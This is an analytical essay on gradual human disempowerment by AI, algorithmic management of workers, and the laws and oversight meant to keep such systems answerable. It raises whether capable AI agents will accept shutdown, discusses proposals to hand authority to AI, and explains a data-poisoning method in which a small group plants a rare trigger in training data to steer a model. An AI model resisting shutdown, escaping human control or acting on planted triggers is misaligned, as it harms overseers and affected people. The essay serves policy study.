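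The criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural norms that could hold AI back. They worry that a country that restrains AI will fall behind those that don't, so the most powerful economies could end up with the least powerful citizens. The precedents are also mixed. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a failed revolt can strengthen those in power.

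The timing of resistance matters. The writers had leverage because studios needed scripts. If they had waited until AI could write all of them, a strike would have done the studios little harm. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it, but by then people might have fewer ways to make that unrest effective.

### Would AI or its owners have the power?

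People would own the AI systems that replaced workers and decide how governments used them. So most people may lose influence to a few others, rather than humanity as a whole losing it. The oil states are a better example of this than of a handover to machines, because their rulers are human.

This objection seems right about the early stages. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* predicts that companies and politicians who adopt AI first will gain power from it, which will encourage their rivals to follow. Later, a company's board might change direction against its AI's advice and see the share price collapse because the AI's strategy was better. The owners would still have their legal rights but could use them only at great cost. Similarly, officials might not understand the systems that run a public service well enough to change them.

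Kulveit and colleagues think AI work may become too fast, extensive and complex for anyone to oversee. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't secure power when technology changes quickly. During the Industrial Revolution, England's landowners started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports the claim about owners more than the claim about AI, since the landowners lost power to other people.

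Who has the power may make little difference to the replaced caseworker, but it matters more for how she should respond. If a few owners are in charge, she can campaign to tax them, break up their companies or vote out the politicians who protect them. If nobody is really in charge, winning that campaign would not be enough.

### Would a slow spread give people time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society in much the way electricity did. They think people often confuse progress in AI methods with the much slower work of turning those methods into products and reorganising institutions around them. They expect that work to take decades. They also expect people to remain in control, and more and more jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

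If they are right, employers will still need people and implicit alignment will continue. The history of electrification supports their view, since factories saw their largest gains from electricity only after owners rearranged the floor. Epoch's tests also support it, since none of the leading models met the standard for employees in November 2026.

AI use has spread much faster than institutions have reorganised around it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to a report that Sharma and colleagues cite. In some workplaces, the work itself has also changed quickly. Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90 per cent of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). An AI company is unusually keen to adopt AI and its work suits the technology well, so this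 is a poor guide to hospitals or councils, but it shows how quickly work can change after AI is adopted.

A slow change gives people more time to correct mistakes than a fast one, but they may not use it. American cities spent about 20 years taking the roadway away from pedestrians, and by the end most people had accepted it. The supervisors Narayanan and Kapoor describe would also have to be able to change the result. A caseworker who signs hundreds of decisions she can't check still has a job but has little influence over them.

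### Could AI help people keep control?

People might also use AI to protect their influence. 80,000 Hours lists the view that if humanity avoids the other dangers of AI, advanced systems will help it deal with this one by default. An assistant that served its user well could warn her that a new contract waived her right to appeal, or find other people with the same complaint. It could also do much of the work that researchers did to make sense of Uber drivers' data.

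Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. But companies and governments would have delegates too, probably better ones. If a landlord's AI can write 50 letters for every one the tenant's AI writes, the tenant may be no better off than when they both wrote their own.

Present assistants also need to improve. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. It was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, selecting the answers it rated highest made little difference to how common such replies were, so developers would have to train for human empowerment deliberately.

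Noticing the problem is also not always enough. AI assistants could explain to the two physiotherapy clinics in the earlier example why neither can afford to be the only one with a receptionist, and could even draft an agreement, but the clinics would still need a way to enforce it.

### Handing decisions to AI on purpose

Some people would welcome handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. They draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer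 than human drivers.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he described future laboratories in which AI systems would lead the research and "be ordering humans" around. He has said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

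Rival executives objected to a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it a "terrible idea", Castro reports. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic, but Castro reports that he cited essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight. Axios stands by its report.

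Amodei accused rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products. Castro also suggests the leaders may differ less in practice than in what they say. All of these companies sell systems that take over more and more work, and each has a commercial interest in seeming the most trustworthy.

In his reply, Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful, because a passenger in a self-driving car still decides where to go. But many tasks can add up to something like government. If AI assesses every claim, sets every rota and drafts every rule, elected politicians may find little they can still change. Handing over tasks can also become hard to reverse. Cities might rebuild their roads for self-driving cars, as they once did for human drivers, until nobody has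 the skill or permission to drive.

80,000 Hours accepts that some futures of this kind might be good, with people flourishing in a society run by benevolent AI systems. It worries that people could slip into one unintentionally, in a form that few of them would endorse. A society that chose to delegate decisions, and could check the results and take the decisions back, would be in a different position because the AI would still be serving its people.

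Many insiders may see no alternative. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI laboratory who said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the industry's "silent consensus". In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. As with the run on the bank, the belief could help bring about the outcome. Workers and voters who think they have already lost are unlikely to bargain over the terms while employers and governments still need them.

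## What keeps such systems answerable to the people they affect?

A warehouse packer can bargain over the software that sets her rate as long as her employer needs her, but she has to know what it measures and be able to reach someone who can change it. She has more power if she can appeal its mistakes or find other work, and more still if she and her colleagues can get a harmful system switched off. Legislators, unions and courts have tried to give people each of these powers, with uneven results.

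### Knowing what the system measures

Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to her. Employers may not enforce a quota that keeps her from taking a meal break or using the toilet, and she can ask for 90 days of her own speed records. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws.

In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million under the law for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, at $100 each. Amazon appealed, repeating that it has no fixed quotas. A target that depends on how the rest of a site performs is hard to disclose usefully, because a packer who knows she must stay above 90 per cent of the site's average still can't work out at noon how many boxes she needs by the end of her shift.

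Disclosure laws also depend on employers admitting that they are covered. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software. Student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) and found only 18 published audits. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does.

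European workers can ask for their data themselves. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld claims by six Uber drivers who wanted to know how the company's systems matched them with passengers, priced trips and used ratings. The Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission presents as simplification, may soon make such requests harder by changing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a trade union institute's study that applied the changes to four past cases. Under the changes, an employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute, which is how the Uber drivers used their requests. The European Parliament was still debating the package in November 2026.

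Some decisions take effect too gradually for the people affected to question them. A driver notices when Uber closes her account, but a freelancer whose search ranking slips sees only that she is getting fewer invitations from clients, as Wang (2026) describes in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*. She can't tell whether the software has demoted her or demand has fallen. A platform could solve this by showing each freelancer how often her profile appeared in searches this month and last.

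### A say before the software arrives

In Germany, an employer that wants to introduce software capable of monitoring staff needs the agreement of the works council, if there is one. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The employer therefore has a reason to listen to the council before signing a contract with a vendor, when changes are easier to make.

Representatives also need to understand what they are negotiating about. A 2021 German law gives works councils the right to bring in outside technical experts when an employer introduces AI, and CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, recommends this right as a model. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* describes a project that goes further and suggests a moderated dialogue in which staff help to specify a system. The project treats assistive software differently from software to which an employer delegates decisions.

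A works council's right to a say over workplace software has limits. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The company couldn't see what employees typed, so the software didn't help it monitor them. But software can change a job even when no one uses it to monitor staff, for instance by leading colleagues to expect more drafts.

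An OECD experiment tested consultation more directly. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) describes laboratory sessions in which workers from three German manufacturing firms took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system. Changes to the system affected both productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives consulted one another about the design and agreed on one that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

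In an invented example, a tablet shows assemblers each step of a job and counts down the seconds. Managers want the tablet because assemblers miss fewer steps with it, but the assemblers dislike the countdown. Removing the countdown might satisfy the assemblers and keep most of the benefit for managers, but managers may never learn this if they don't ask the assemblers.

Aloisi and De Stefano say the experiment showed that consultation preserved productivity gains. Milanez more cautiously reports that the participants judged that the gains would survive. A design that pleases everyone in a simulation could still slow a real production line after a few months. Milanez also calls for tests with more participants and in other sectors and countries. Germany is a favourable place for such a test because managers there are used to negotiating with councils that can hold up new software. A company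 with many sites could learn more by consulting staff before installation at a random half of them, then comparing the two groups' output, injuries and resignations a year later.

Software changes people's work even where unions are strong. FEPS's *Algorithmic management in traditional workplaces* (2024) draws on case studies from Finland, Sweden and Norway, where unions are among the strongest in the world, and reports significant effects on workers in industries from warehousing to journalism. How much say workers have depends partly on when they learn about a system. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers who hear about it shortly before installation have no real influence, and want unions to bargain over its introduction and design.

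In the United States, unions can negotiate contracts that limit automated management. The Teamsters' agreement with UPS, the delivery company, bars the company from dismissing a driver based solely on GPS data unless the driver has been dishonest. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* surveys unionised workers about their experience of such clauses. Most American workers don't have a union, so they lack this protection.

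### A reviewer who can change the result

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the American labour board that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) cites the episode as background to a California law that, from July 2027, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone on the basis of software alone. If they rely primarily on software, a person must first corroborate its output. Employers can still score people as before, however, and the reviewer may have only the software's own numbers to check that output against.

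The EU's GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, for instance when a contract makes such a decision necessary, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on that score. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass on the score.

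The Dutch cases against Uber suggest that a real review requires hearing the affected person's side and giving reviewers enough information and authority to change the outcome. Four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Uber hadn't heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had that information and authority, as Turki reports.

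Studies of people who review software's decisions give mixed results. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but Jędrzej Niklas reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100, partly because they lacked time and feared their supervisors. In the United States, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests flagged by software in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

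Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about each family, which probably helped.

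People don't always trust software more than they trust one another. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments in which participants followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the human. Civil servants who took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal didn't show this pattern, and the researchers suggest the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

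*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect. It warns that a nominal reviewer can make a faulty system seem acceptable, and proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that oversight works. The hotline suggests that this is possible, but the test has to measure more than how often reviewers disagree with the software. The Polish clerks changed about one profile in 200, which might have been good work if the software misclassified about that many people, but would mean they missed nearly all the errors if it misclassified one in ten.

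Even a good appeal process helps only the people who use it. According to the health research group KFF, private insurers in America's Medicare scheme for older people refused 3.4 million requests to approve care in 2022. Patients or their doctors appealed about one refusal in ten, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 83 per cent of those. Software didn't make all of the refusals, and the ones nobody appealed may have been sounder, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But an institution that reverses most of the decisions people appeal should look for the same mistakes in the decisions nobody challenged.

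### Leaving, and refusing together

Customers and workers can sometimes hold a system to account by leaving it. Employees' workarounds and complaints also count for more if the employer fears that they will resign. Both leaving and the threat of it depend on having somewhere better to go. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) found that people doing small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk responded so little to pay that an employer who cut it by 10 per cent would have lost only about 1 per cent of the work.

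The rent applicant can't change councils without moving house, so the closest she can get to exit is applying another way. If the council keeps a telephone line and a front desk, it also learns from how many people choose them. When job applicants in the Philippines could choose their interviewer, most chose the AI, which was better evidence that it suited them than a lack of complaints would have been.

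People who can't afford to leave can sometimes refuse together. In the #DeclineNow campaign, couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash agreed to turn down orders below a minimum payment. When a courier declines an order, DoorDash offers it to others for slightly more. Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner modelled the campaign in *Decline Now* (2024) and found that couriers gain on average, but that participants benefit only if there aren't many more couriers than orders. Otherwise they lose work to couriers who accept everything. The model suggests that couriers could reduce the surplus by organising shifts.

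Workers can also influence software through the data it learns from. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) considers a group that makes up a fraction α of the people whose data a company uses to train a model. The members agree to plant the same unusual signal in their data, paired with the answer they want the model to give. Their success is the share of cases in which the trained model gives that answer when it sees the signal. If the model fits its data as well as possible, this success is at least

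1 − ξ(1 − α)/α,

where ξ is how often the signal appears in other people's data.

Suppose a freelance platform trains a model on 100,000 CVs to recognise skills. A hundred freelancers label themselves as translators and add to their CVs a character that otherwise appears in about one CV in 10,000. The character then appears in about 110 CVs, at least 100 of them labelled as translators', so the model will classify a CV with the character as a translator's at least 90 per cent of the time. A common word would not work, because thousands of other CVs would also contain it, most of them with other labels.

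Hardt and colleagues tested the theory in more than 2,000 training runs on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelance platform, and very small groups gained substantial control over the model. But these were the researchers' own models, and a real platform might find the character and delete it. In the strategy above, members also choose the labels, whereas an employer usually decides who counts as a good applicant. A group of swindlers could use the method equally well. It gives workers something to bargain with, but a platform that explained its ranking and accepted corrections would be better for everyone.

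### Switching the system off

If a system is harmful by design, correcting individual decisions isn't enough. In the Netherlands, campaigners and a trade union federation challenged SyRI, a government system that combined records from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. The ruling concerned the law itself, so nobody had to prove that the software had wrongly accused them. Robodebt, by contrast, ran for more than four years before a court stopped it.

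EU law now requires companies to act in some cases without waiting for a court. Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform must evaluate its automated systems at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, it must take steps, which can include changing the system or stopping its use. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers in ordinary workplaces to have a duty to suspend harmful systems too.

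More capable AI agents also raise the question of whether they will accept being stopped. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

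This order of priorities is sensible, but it mainly protects whoever runs the model. If an agent stops work on a tenant's claim because finishing it would break a rule, she is better off only if a caseworker then takes over. She also can't shut the agent down herself. The council has to be willing to do that, and it needs staff who can still process claims without the agent. It could check whether they can by having them handle one day's claims by hand every few months.

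### Which of these rights people had in December 2026

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Four of 27 countries met the deadline of 2 December | People who work through platforms |
| EU AI Act, employment rules | Ban on reading emotions in force since February 2025; duties for high-risk systems originally due in August 2026 | Staff and applicants, if the software counts as AI |
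| GDPR | In force; changes under debate | Anyone in the EU whose personal data an organisation uses |
| EU Quality Jobs Act | Not yet proposed | Employees in general, if unions get their way |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | Signed; applies from 1 July 2027 | Workers in California |
| State warehouse quota laws | In force in five states | Workers in large warehouses |

The Platform Work Directive is the most complete of these laws. In certain circumstances, countries must presume that platform workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems, give them access to human review of significant decisions and let them contest those decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). A person must decide whether to suspend or close an account. Reviewers must have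 the training and authority to overrule the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Most of them will have to wait for these rights. Only Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania met the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Unions warn that some of the other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

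Companies may also avoid responsibility by hiring through other companies. A subcontractor that employs a food delivery courier may have no power over the app that directs her. In *Employees without Employers* (2026), Bronowicka and Kocher support a proposal from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to make food delivery platforms employ their couriers directly.

The AI Act also covers ordinary workplaces. It treats AI for recruiting, monitoring and evaluating people as high-risk, and employers that use it will have to inform workers and have people with the necessary competence and authority oversee it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties until December 2027 at the latest. The duties also won't cover a simple program that counts scans and issues warnings if it doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach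 most workplace surveillance*, notes that most of the management tools in the OECD's survey are not AI. The same survey found that 67 per cent of American firms use software to sanction workers, against 4 per cent in Europe. Stan attributes the difference to the law, which would mean that Europe's older rules already limit the practice considerably, though unions and management customs differ too.

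Aloisi and De Stefano also point out that an employer can comply fully with data protection rules and still set an unreasonable target. They want the Quality Jobs Act to fill gaps like this by requiring employers to assess risks before they introduce a system and by giving workers a right to independent human review. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) adds the unions' demand that people keep authority over employment decisions. The Commission plans to include a chapter on algorithmic management in the Act, but had not published it as of 7 December. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gave 15 December as the expected publication date and reported that unions were already asking for a rewrite.

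Legal protection in the United States varies by state. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a No Robo Bosses bill in October 2025 and signed a narrower one in September 2026, along with a ban on workplace surveillance tools that infer emotions. Kobie (2026) observes in *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* that people there can still take orders from software. A similar federal bill, introduced in the Senate in 2023, expired without a vote.

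The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, decided in 2025 to aim for a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The convention would bind only the countries that ratify it.

### Measuring whether people still have influence

These laws protect individuals and workplaces. A country could enforce them all and still not notice a slow loss of people's influence across its whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose indicators to watch in the economy, culture and the state.

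| Proposed indicator | Could anyone measure it now? |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Yes, statistical offices already publish it |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | Only roughly, by surveying or auditing firms |
| AI spending that no person supervises | Inside a firm, from payment records; no national figures |
| Share of widely consumed content that AI mainly produced | Partly, where platforms label it or can detect it |
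| How common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | Partly, through surveys and chat records |
| Complexity of legislation | Yes, by length, cross-references and tests of readers |
| AI's role in lawmaking, courts and security | Partly, if governments publish registers; least for security |
| Whether democratic methods still change outcomes | With difficulty, by comparing voters' wishes with later policy |

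The easiest indicators to measure are the least informative about influence. Labour's share of income can fall because of monopolies or trade, and laws were getting longer well before AI. Testing whether people can apply a law would be more useful than counting its pages. Every few years, a parliament could ask a sample of citizens and of its own members to work out, without help from AI, what a particular tenant is owed under a new law.

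The share of decisions that AI makes is closer to what matters, but surveys like the Eurobarometer can't show whether managers study each case or approve every recommendation within seconds. Auditors could sample decisions at random and record how long the manager spent on each and what information the manager had besides the software's output.

People's influence also shows in what changes after they object. The council could publish how many tenants challenged an award each year, how many awards it corrected, and how many of those corrections led it to change the form or rule behind the award. Wikipedia's editors had this last kind of influence, because their complaints changed the bot. If the council corrected hundreds of awards a year but never changed the form, appeals would help the tenants who made them, but everyone else's awards would still depend on the same form.
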